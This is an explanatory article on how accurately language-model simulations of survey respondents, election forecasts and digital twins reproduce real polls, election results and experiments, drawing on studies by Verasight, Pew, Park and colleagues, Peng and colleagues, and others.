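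In their next experiment in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and also gave it each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Its estimates became more accurate for the generic ballot but less accurate for Trump's approval, and they remained far off on immigration.

This is surprising because extra information about a person normally helps a pollster predict their answers. Morris and colleagues explain that an ordinary statistical model learns from real survey answers how much weight to give each fact. A language model learns from text written for other purposes, so it may give a new fact far too much weight or too little.

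In another experiment, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about subjects beyond politics, including health care, technology and education. The average error was 14.5 points. Morris and colleagues left out questions that allowed several answers because the simulation did so badly on them.

Verasight measures error as the average miss across all the answers to a question. If a real poll finds 40% approval, 55% disapproval and 5% "don't know", and a simulation gives 43%, 53% and 4%, the misses are 3, 2 and 1 points, for an average of 2. The error in net approval (approval minus disapproval) is larger, at 5 points, because the simulation gives −10 and the poll −15.

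Multiplying the average miss by the number of possible answers and halving the result gives the share of simulated respondents who would have to switch answers to match the poll. That share is 3% in this example, and it was over 40% in the experiment with 52 questions, which had 305 possible answers in total.

### The strongest version

For the June 2026 report, Morris and colleagues built the best simulation they could and named it THESEUS. It worked as follows:

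1. They drew 1,000 records of adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Each simulated respondent, or agent, therefore had a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. They added facts about the area, such as its 2020 presidential vote.
2. Census records don't include politics, so they used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits.
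3. They gave GPT-5.4 the full profile and had it reason about the person, then assign a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions.
4. They weighted the agents as a pollster would weight people, and added up the probabilities.

The average error over the 16 questions was 6.6 points. The table shows nine of these questions and the share of agents who would have to switch answers on each, calculated from Verasight's figures.

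| Question | Average error | Agents who would have to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump approval | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 points | 10% |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of tax money | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 points | 14% |
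| Considering a candidate from a new party | 10.1 points | 25% |
| Choosing between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 11.0 points | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 points | 32% |

A truly random sample of 1,000 people would typically miss by about 1 point on this measure through chance alone. The typical miss is 2 points for a random sample of 250 and 6.6 points for a sample of about 25, so on the average question THESEUS was about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people. That is a very small sample, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulation because real pollsters can't get a truly random sample.

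Morris and colleagues say the method works when the answer follows from a person's political identity. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot. This explanation fits the table better than the claim in the report's summary that the method "only works on the questions everyone already polls". The Iran question concerned a recent event, but opinion on it probably divides along party lines, and the error was fairly small. The error was twice as large for deportation, a much older subject. The Venezuela question asked how much people had heard, which their party doesn't determine.

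The prompt may also have caused some of the errors. It tells the model that many Americans have never considered "DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform, deportation policy", and that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics. Those four subjects had four of the five largest errors. Deportation is an odd choice for the list, since Trump campaigned on it. If the instruction produced 14 points too many "don't know" answers on deportation, taken equally from supporters and opponents, that would account for the whole 9.2-point error.

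This is only a possibility, but it weakens Verasight's claim that the problem "is the model itself". It does little to help companies that sell simulations, because whoever writes the prompt for a new question can't know how many people will have no opinion.

The good results on Trump's approval also depend heavily on human surveys. The researchers took the proportions of Democrats and Republicans from Verasight's 15,000 interviews, so GPT-5.4 mainly had to predict that Republicans tend to approve of Trump and Democrats don't. The real answers used for comparison came from the same interviews, pooled from surveys between May 2025 and March 2026, so a close match doesn't show that THESEUS could have tracked changes in approval during that period.

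Using a better model didn't reliably improve accuracy in these tests, though newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate as its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic polls also did worse than polling averages in the November Senate elections. Having the model reason about each agent before answering improved THESEUS the most, cutting its average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

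### Why more agents do not help

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a truly random sample of people, the same increase would cut chance error by more than two-thirds. The difference comes from the two sources of error in any survey, human or simulated:

typical error = √(b² + s² / n)

Here b is the bias, the error that would remain with an unlimited number of respondents, s is how much answers vary from one respondent to the next, and n is the number of respondents. On a yes-or-no question s is at most 50 points, so the s² / n term contributes at most about 2.2 points of error with 500 respondents and 0.7 with 5,000.

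A random sample with honest answers has no bias, so its typical error falls from 2.2 points with 500 people to 0.7 with 5,000. If the bias b is 6.7 points, about what Verasight found, the typical error is 7.1 points with 500 agents and 6.7 with 5,000, and no number of agents will bring it below 6.7. For THESEUS, adding agents helped even less, because each agent gave probabilities instead of a single answer, which makes s smaller.

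The margin of error formula covers only the part of the error that shrinks as the number of agents grows. It gives 4.4 points for 500 agents, 1.4 for 5,000 and 0.1 for a million. A company could therefore correctly calculate and print a margin of 0.1 points for a result that is 7 points off. That margin would measure only how much the result might change if the company ran the same simulation again with new agents.

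Steffen Jahn and three colleagues showed that this kind of stability is weak evidence that simulated answers match human ones. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes how they repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They created 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and surveyed three samples of real people for comparison. The simulated samples became "surprisingly good at reproducing themselves" without becoming equally good at reproducing the human answers.

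Agreement between different companies' models is also weak evidence that they are accurate. When Morris and colleagues combined GPT with Claude, the overall error hardly changed, which suggests that the two models share most of their mistakes.

A company could base an honest error range on how far its past estimates were from human survey results. For THESEUS, the average error ranged from about 2 to about 13 points across 16 test questions. Even that range would be a rough guide for a new question, because someone would have to judge whether the question was more like the one about presidential approval or the one about Venezuela.

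### Are group differences exaggerated or compressed?

THESEUS was less accurate for groups than for the whole population. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The error was between 7.6 and 9.6 points for groups defined by education, and in the high single digits for most racial and age groups. A real poll of 1,000 people might include 300 Republicans, and chance alone would produce an average error of only about 2 points in their answers.

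The topline can be much more accurate than the subgroup estimates because errors cancel. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and the two parties are equally large. If a simulation gives 66% and 34%, it is 14 points wrong about each party but correctly puts overall support at 50%. That would satisfy a campaign that only wants the topline, but the party estimates would badly mislead one that wants to know which voters to approach.

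In this example the simulated parties are too alike, as Morris and colleagues also found. Their simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough, and their simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough. Pew found instead that twins exaggerated group differences.

Pew's and Verasight's findings are mostly about different groups, so they conflict less than they seem to. Pew's statement is about demographic groups, such as racial groups. Verasight found answers pulled toward the middle only when it divided agents by party, and reports no such problem for Black voters, young people or college graduates. Both could be right if models exaggerate how much a person's answers depend on race or age, while something in THESEUS weakened the effect of party.

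The way THESEUS assigned political traits could have done that. Morris and colleagues describe separate statistical models that predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographic and geographic facts. Suppose 90% of real Republicans in some group voted for Trump, compared with 60% of the group as a whole. If the vote model didn't use an agent's party, only about 60% of the agents labeled Republican would be assigned a Trump vote. The rest would have voted for someone else or not at all, and GPT-5.4 would reasonably give them more moderate answers. The agents' race came directly from census records, so it would not have this problem.

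Morris and colleagues checked the predicted traits and found that they differed from the real distributions by about 3.6 points. But they compared only national totals, which could be exactly right for both party and past vote even if many agents had the wrong combination of the two. A digital twin in the strict sense avoids this problem because its party and past vote come from the same real person.

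The answer format may also matter. THESEUS collected probabilities, so an agent that leaned slightly toward one side counted partly for each. In Verasight's first experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to choose a single answer for each persona, and it overstated both sides of the zoning question, which looks more like Pew's result. That experiment also used real people's traits and an older model, so it can't show which difference was responsible. Researchers could test the effect of format by asking the same twins the same questions twice, once for a single answer and once for probabilities.

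Pew and Verasight also differ on which party's answers simulations get most wrong. Pew found the largest errors among Republicans, while THESEUS had its largest errors among Democrats. A pollster therefore can't fix a simulation with a standard correction, such as moving every Republican figure a few points to the right, because the correction that improved Pew's twins might make another company's agents worse.

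A simulation can get every topline right and still be wrong about how one person's opinions fit together. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, on 52 attitudes. One of its measures was how much of the variation in people's answers a single dimension could explain. That share would be high if everyone's opinions followed neatly from being on the left or the right. Many people hold mixed views, and a researcher who wants to know who they are or how many there are needs a simulation that reproduces those combinations accurately.

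### Feeding the agents current news

The Ash Center essay, *Using AI for Political Polling*, argued in June 2024 that simulated respondents could make up for old training data by looking up current news coverage. Verasight tested a similar approach.

Morris and colleagues added current news to the agents' prompts, and on most questions the results got worse. The agents' answers moved toward the national split of opinion that the news implied. For example, if the coverage suggested that 40% of the country approved of a policy, a Republican agent with a 90% chance of approving and a Democratic agent with a 10% chance might both move to about 40%. The overall approval figure could still be reasonable, but the differences between agents would disappear.

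Another method worked better. Morris and colleagues had the model research a question and estimate the national result separately, without pretending to be anyone. They then shifted all the agents' probabilities until the overall result was halfway between the agents' original total and this separate estimate. The shift was the same size for every agent on the log-odds scale, which means adding one constant, d, to each agent's value of

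ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of a given answer. Suppose half the agents are Republicans with a 90% chance of approving and half are Democrats with a 10% chance, so overall approval is 50%. If the separate estimate is 40%, the target is 45%. A d of about −0.54 achieves this and leaves the Republicans at about 84% and the Democrats at about 6%. The total has moved, but the two parties are still far apart.

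Adding current information helped especially on difficult questions about recent events, so the Ash Center essay was right that it can improve a simulation, but adding it is harder than the essay suggested. Verasight's test doesn't rule out more careful ways of adding it. Tailoring the news to each simulated person, as Aaru is said to do, might preserve the differences between them. But the company would still need to know how such a person reacts to the news, and a news story doesn't usually include that.

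As the national topline depends more on the separate estimate, the agents contribute less to that figure and mainly add a breakdown by group. In THESEUS, those breakdowns were less accurate than the toplines.

Like any simulation that relies on current news, this one has little basis for an estimate until pollsters have asked real people about the subject. Morris and colleagues see the same difficulty with training a model further on survey answers. They expect that this could reduce the errors considerably, but someone would first have to run a survey for any question about a new event.

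## Simulated forecasts of the 2024 and 2026 US elections

Pew and Verasight judged their simulations against surveys, which can also be wrong. Elections are a firmer test because officials count the ballots. They also test something different, because a simulated election result is a prediction. Predictions are judged only by their accuracy, and Recht accepts that nobody has to interview voters to make one.

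Elections should be easy for silicon sampling to predict, since party and past vote explain most people's choices. Verasight calls them "arguably a best-case scenario for the method", but its own simulation of 14 Senate races in 2026 did somewhat worse than the polls. Aaru's forecast of the 2024 presidential election was too close to 50–50 to prove much.

### Aaru's forecast for 2024

Chua (2024), in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, describes how Aaru recreated the electorate in key states with a thousand or more agents in each. Aaru gave the agents hundreds of personality traits and news up to midnight on the Sunday before the vote, then asked who they would vote for. It ran the simulation several times and published each favorite's chance of winning:

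| Contest | Aaru's favorite | Chance of winning | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Trump |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Trump |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Trump |
| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | Trump |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | Trump |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | Trump |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | Trump |
| Montana Senate | Sheehy (R) | 92.5% | Sheehy |
| Nebraska Senate | Fischer (R) | 93.6% | Fischer |
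| Ohio Senate | Brown (D) | 54.2% | Moreno (R) |

On 2 November 2024, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidency. Silver Bulletin, whose forecast used real polls, gave her 48.2% that day. Both forecasts were close to even. Trump's win was only about 1.05 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under Aaru's, so it is very weak evidence that the polls beat the AI.

Ebanks, Katz and King explain in *ElectIt*, their forecast of congressional races, that such probabilities have to be judged over many events. If a forecaster gives many candidates a 10% chance, about 10% of them should win. Telling a 50.5% forecast from a 48.2% one this way would require a margin of error of about 2.3 points. By the usual formula, that takes about 1,800 elections, or more than 7,000 years of presidential contests.

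The four states that Aaru got wrong are closer to one piece of evidence against its forecast than four, because a candidate who does unexpectedly badly in Michigan usually does so in Wisconsin too. If the states were independent, Aaru's odds would imply only a 4% chance of Harris losing all four, and her losses would be strong evidence against the forecast.

A forecast of the vote margin is easier to check. Semafor's *No people, no problem* reported in September 2024 that Aaru forecast Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points. She lost it by about 1.5 points, so the forecast was off by about 5.7, though some voters may have changed their minds before the election.

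After the election, Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink said that the company was "within the margin of error — so we did well", according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). "Margin of error" doesn't apply here, because Aaru sampled no people. The 50.5% was also a chance of winning, not a share of the vote. A poll that puts a candidate at 51%, plus or minus 3 points, is wrong by more than its margin if the candidate gets 45%, but no election result could fall outside a margin around a 50.5% chance of winning.

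Fink's other defense was that "a coin flip is a coin flip". That is fair, but it also means the election didn't support Fink's claim, in the same interview, that AI polling is "still more accurate" than traditional polling.

### Why past elections are a poor test

A company could avoid the long wait by testing its simulation on hundreds of past elections, but the model may have been trained on the results, a problem called leakage. A model that simulates Georgia voters in 2020 may get the result right because the result was in its training data. Verasight's report notes that such a test can't separate "modelling skill from memory".

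One precaution is to use an election held after the model's training data ends. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) describes a simulation of the 2024 votes of 2,882 ANES participants, using a model whose training data ended in June 2024. The model couldn't have memorized the result, but it also couldn't have learned that Harris was the nominee, because Joe Biden didn't withdraw until July.

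A cutoff date doesn't stop the researchers from knowing who won, either. They can try several prompts and, without meaning to cheat, choose the one whose answer looks most sensible. An out-of-sample test avoids both problems if the researchers fix their estimates before the vote.

### Verasight's test in November 2026

Morris, Leff and Enns did this for 14 competitive Senate races, in five steps:

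1. They started from a table that divides the population into 21 million cells, each a detailed type of person. They calibrated it to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party.
2. They drew 1,000 personas per state from this table.
3. They had GPT-6-sol, an advanced OpenAI model, estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.
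4. They combined these probabilities into a forecast for each race and froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day.
5. After the vote, they compared the forecasts, and the polling averages from the same day, with the returns that The New York Times had reported by 5 November.

They measured the error in the margin between the two main candidates, which is twice the error in each candidate's share. The errors below therefore look larger than they would on the scale Verasight used for its opinion questions.

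Their main measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To calculate it, square the error in each race, average the squares, and take the square root. Three YouGov polls in Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, make a convenient example. YouGov understated the Democrat's margin by 1.2 points in Maine, 3 in Ohio and 8.1 in Texas, so:

RMSE = √((1.2² + 3² + 8.1²) / 3) = √25.35 ≈ 5.0 points

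The average size of the three errors is 4.1 points. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives extra weight to large misses, and Texas accounts for 86% of the sum of the squared errors. Bias is the average error after misses in opposite directions offset each other. All three polls were too Republican, so their bias is also 4.1 points. If the Texas poll had been 8.1 points too Democratic instead, the bias would have been only 1.3 points, toward the Democrats, but the RMSE would still have been 5.0.

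Verasight's results were:

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Bias toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

### How much the gap means

The polls did slightly better on all three measures. They called one more race correctly. If two equally good methods made unrelated errors in 14 independent races, the gap between their RMSEs would be at least this large about a third of the time. That estimate is rough, because the same surprises affect both methods and all the races.

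Most of the gap comes from the simulation's stronger lean toward Republicans. The RMSE combines the lean with the errors that vary from race to race:

RMSE² = bias² + (race-to-race error)²

This gives a race-to-race error of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. So the simulation was nearly as good as the polls at predicting which Democrats would do better than others, but worse at predicting how well Democrats would do overall.

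One election is weak evidence about a general lean. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) writes that polls had last underestimated Democrats overall in 2012. A simulation that was 2 points more Republican than the polls, as this one was, might have been more accurate than the polls in 2016 or 2020.

The comparison also depends on which polls are used. A polling average is harder to beat than a typical poll. Stevenson found that in up to six toss-up Senate races, the final polls from The New York Times and Siena missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, and Emerson's by 7.15. The gap between those pollsters is much larger than the gap between Verasight's simulation and the polling averages.

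The returns were preliminary, so later counts could have changed the figures slightly. A more serious concern is that all three researchers have ties to Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. Because they froze the forecasts, they could not adjust the simulation after the vote, but they still chose which simulation to test.

Companies that sell simulations can say that theirs are better. Ben Warner of Electric Twin told Silver Bulletin months before the election that academics' failure to get the technique to work doesn't show that a company with more time and money can't. Electric Twin makes several predictions for each synthetic respondent, using different models and prompts, and averages them. That might help, although combining GPT with Claude hardly changed the error in Verasight's earlier opinion test. Electric Twin could best settle the matter by publishing its own forecasts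 before an election.

### The voters who turned out

Turnout may explain much of the simulation's lean. Trump won in 2024 by about 1.5 points, but Morris cites a large survey of voters, The Voter Poll, in which 2026 voters had favored Harris by about 5 points. A forecaster who assumed the same electorate as in 2024 would therefore have included too many Trump voters.

The size of the resulting error is easy to estimate. The 6.5-point difference means that about 3.25% of the electorate would have to be Harris voters instead of Trump voters. In The Voter Poll, Harris voters backed Democrats for the House by 97% to 2%, and Trump voters backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. The forecast would then be too Republican by

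3.25 × (0.95 + 0.84) ≈ 5.8 points

That is almost exactly the simulation's bias. The match may be a coincidence, since these are national House figures and the simulation may have included some change in turnout. But Verasight calibrated its personas to the 2024 results, and some of the simulation's largest errors were for people who hadn't voted that year.

Pollsters could ask people whether they planned to vote. In the September and October polls that Strength In Numbers ran with Verasight, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, and Morris expected a final House margin of about 14. In the last of these polls, those who had skipped the 2024 election favored Democrats 70% to 22%, compared with 71% to 25% in The Voter Poll.

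This is good evidence for Weatherby and Recht's view that asking people matters, because the answers contained information about 2026 that nobody could have inferred from the 2024 results. But many pollsters used those answers poorly. With hindsight, Morris blames most of the polls' error on pollsters' models of who would vote, especially models that relied heavily on past voting.

### Could such a simulation replace polls?

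Verasight's simulation used no new interviews about the Senate races, but it depended on older interviews. Its inputs included the 2024 results, which are public, and Pew's party figures, which Pew got by asking people which party they identified with. If simulations like this replaced every survey, their makers would have no current party figures for the next election and would have to use old ones or guess.

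So the test assessed the AI as a substitute for state polls while national surveys continued. Such a substitute could be useful in a state where nobody has polled. To show that the AI adds anything there, a researcher would have to compare it with a much simpler forecast, such as the state's last presidential result adjusted for the national swing.

A language model can also learn poll results by reading about them. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots in October 2026 who would win. When Wheeler told them to read the polls and betting markets first, all ten said Democrats would take the Senate. Without that material, six said Republicans would keep it. Democrats won 56 seats. The test was informal, with one answer from each chatbot and no personas, but it suggests that much of an AI forecast's accuracy can come from other people's polls.

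### Other simulations of the 2026 elections

A simulation of the House elections erred in the opposite direction from Verasight's. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave each persona a biography and memories of important events, and showed some personas news. The personas then reasoned in several stages, modeled on research into how people answer survey questions, before saying whether and how they would vote.

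The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues reasonably listed "leftward bias" among the method's persistent problems. But if Democrats won by about 14 points, as Morris projected, the simulation was about 4.7 points too high and the polls were about 5.3 points too low, so the polls accounted for about half of the simulation's apparent 10-point error.

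This doesn't make the simulation better than the polls, because it covered only one week of one campaign and its uncertainty was substantial. Predicting the winner was no achievement either. Scott (2026), in *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that every forecaster in the same journal issue expected Democrats to take the House. Verasight's simulation was too Republican and this one was too Democratic, so a campaign that bought a third simulation would have no obvious way to correct it in advance.

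Neither Aaru nor Electric Twin appears to have published a forecast of the 2026 midterms. Aaru has taken down the page with its 2024 forecast, and most of the clients it now mentions are businesses. Fink predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election.

Verasight is running another out-of-sample test. Morris and colleagues simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before the results came out.

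## Simulated participants in social science

Pollsters want to know how many people hold a view, while social scientists often run experiments to learn what changes it. They might show a message about a new tax to a random half of 2,000 people, show the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether they support the tax. If 56% of those who read the message support it and 50% of the others do, the message had an effect of 6 points. Language models can predict such effects surprisingly well, which is the best evidence for simulation so far. They are much worse at predicting how a particular participant will answer.

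### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in Nature in July 2026 by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer, describes the best-known test. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, says they assembled 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with each experiment's messages and questions, and asked it to estimate how these people would respond. This is silicon sampling, but the researchers used it to estimate the difference between two simulated groups, not the level of support in either.

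In an earlier version of the study, which Cummins summarizes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, predictions for 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and results rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters on average. In the Nature version, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the model and the people seem to have made partly different mistakes.

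GPT-4 might have been trained on some of the results, since the experiments had already taken place. To check for this, the researchers separately analyzed the unpublished studies in their 2024 preprint, which could not have been in the training data, and found a correlation of 0.90.

But GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, an error that correlation doesn't measure. If three messages have real effects of 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. The overestimate doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pick the best message, but it is a problem for someone planning an experiment, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect. A researcher who expects an effect twice its real size will recruit a quarter of the people needed to detect the real effect.

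Other tests suggest that the exaggeration varies a good deal, so halving every prediction would not reliably correct it. Models also do worse on interactions, where an effect depends on another factor (for instance, a message might persuade young people and put off old ones). *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

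### Forecasting trials before the results are out

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tried a more direct method. Researchers often register their plans before they run a trial, describing the treatment, the participants and what they will measure. Vivalt gave these plans to several language models and had them forecast the results. For example, the models forecast how much a set of pricing treatments would change the probability that a visitor to a shop bought something. They forecast the average effect without imitating any shoppers, so Vivalt's result is evidence for AI forecasting but not for synthetic respondents.

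Vivalt took several precautions against leaked results. Each model forecast only trials whose results became public after its training data ended, and it could not search the web. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had already appeared in talks, abstracts or news reports. Vivalt also had each model flag any results it recalled. The models flagged none in the remaining papers but some in the excluded ones, so the check could catch at least some leaks. The forecasts beat a simple benchmark even without the papers that each model forecast best, where leaks were most likely.

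The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of them, from 21 papers, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If the standard deviation of participants' yearly earnings were $10,000, an error of this size would be $530.

That figure is small, but so were most of the real effects. Vivalt's benchmark forecasts the average effect found in the other papers, whatever the treatment, and its median error was 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 39% lower than the benchmark's, and 55% lower on the questions where Vivalt could subtract the chance error in the trials. The plans clearly helped the models predict the results, but much of the variation in results remained unpredictable.

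The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt had each model give a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a reader could tell which ones to trust less. Most simulated polls don't include a comparable estimate of uncertainty.

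One weakness is that most of the 14,103 questions that models wrote were dropped, because Vivalt couldn't match them to a single number in the finished papers. The matching was blind to the forecasts, so Vivalt couldn't have favored questions that the models got right. But trials with detailed plans and clearly reported results may be easier to forecast than the decisions policymakers face. Also, 21 papers is a small number for comparing models.

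Vivalt didn't compare the models with human forecasters on these trials. Vivalt notes that AI has outperformed people in other kinds of forecasting, such as geopolitics, but that is indirect evidence. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) made a more relevant comparison in *Can large language models help predict results*, where GPT-4 and 119 human experts forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that models had caught up with experts on some tasks by 2024.

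### What "85% as accurate" means

A digital twin is harder to get right because it has to match one person. The best-known twins come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers then put each person's full transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer as that person. Their test of the twins included 177 questions from the General Social Survey.

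Park and colleagues reported that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. To get this figure, they had the participants answer the same questions again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 81.25% of the time, and the agents matched their original answers 68.85% of the time:

relative accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The agents were wrong on about 31 questions in 100, not the 15 that a relative accuracy of 0.85 might suggest. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 0.33. Agents given only a person's age, sex, race and ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

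Dividing an agent's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody could fully predict answers that people change from one week to the next, but the result can exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two of that person's answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an agent that always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time. The agent's relative accuracy would be 118%, even though it can't predict when the person will answer "no".

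In a 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. With interviews alone, the match was 69.4%, almost the same as in 2024. Adding each person's survey answers raised it by about 3 points. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

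The same participants also took part in five experiments. In the 2024 version, the agents' effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones. But one of the five human effects was more than ten times as large as any other, and a single extreme case can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Among the other four, the correlation is about 0.75. The agents also exaggerated the effects, by factors of 1.3 to 9. In the revision, even the best-informed agents exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9.

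One of the experiments had almost no effect on people, but agents built only from demographic facts showed a statistically significant effect in both versions. A researcher who had used these agents in place of people would have reported a false finding. Agents built from interviews did not show a significant effect.

### Twins and the people they imitate

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test at Columbia University with Olivier Toubia, whose earlier work had produced the twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to over 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited the real people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and gave the twins the same questions.

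They scored accuracy by distance. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by 1 out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers to each question, which shows whether the twins can tell who will score high and who will score low. To find out how much the personal information helped, they repeated the test with less of it:

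| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers (full persona) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only two points above the 73% scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers score 63%. Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts. It did improve the correlation, but 0.20 is still weak.

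This seems hard to reconcile with the much higher correlations that Park and colleagues reported. The results differ partly because Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for one person, while Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for one question. Nearly everyone rates honesty as more important than fame, so a model can predict that a stranger will too without knowing anything about them. Predicting which of two strangers cares more about fame is much harder.

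People may also be hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on the same personal information and the real answers of up to 650 participants in each study, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The model needed data from about 180 participants to match the twins, which were given no answers to the new questions. The twins therefore performed well by comparison, even though their correlations were poor in absolute terms.

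### Right on average, wrong about everyone

These results are compatible with the good predictions of experiments. Suppose eight people rate a policy from 1 to 7, and four of them, chosen at random, read a message first. Each person has a simulated twin, which is given only the fact of whether that person read the message.

| | People's ratings | Average | Twins' ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
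| No message | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Message | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The message raised the average by 1 point, exactly as the twins predicted, but no twin's answer matches its person's. The twins miss by an average of 1.5 points out of a possible 6, so their accuracy is 0.75, about the same as in Peng and colleagues' studies. The twins' answers are all the same within each group, so they can't show who in the group likes the policy more.

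The predicted effect could be correct even if the twins got both averages wrong. If every twin rated the policy 1 point higher, the averages would be 5 and 6, and the difference between them would not change. An error that is the same in both groups disappears when a researcher subtracts one average from the other. A poll has no second group to subtract, so the whole error stays in the result. Success at predicting experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate how many people support a policy. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer to a question was off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

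### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins differed from people:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the empty persona's answers than to those of the people they imitated.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to those of twins that knew only the 14 demographic facts.
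- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- They leaned toward certain views. They trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On questions with correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge.

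In the October post on silicon sampling, Recht jokes that language models treat all blogging computer science professors in their forties as the same person. Recht asks whether this happens because of the model or because of what researchers tell it. In Peng and colleagues' studies, giving the model much more information did not fix the problem.

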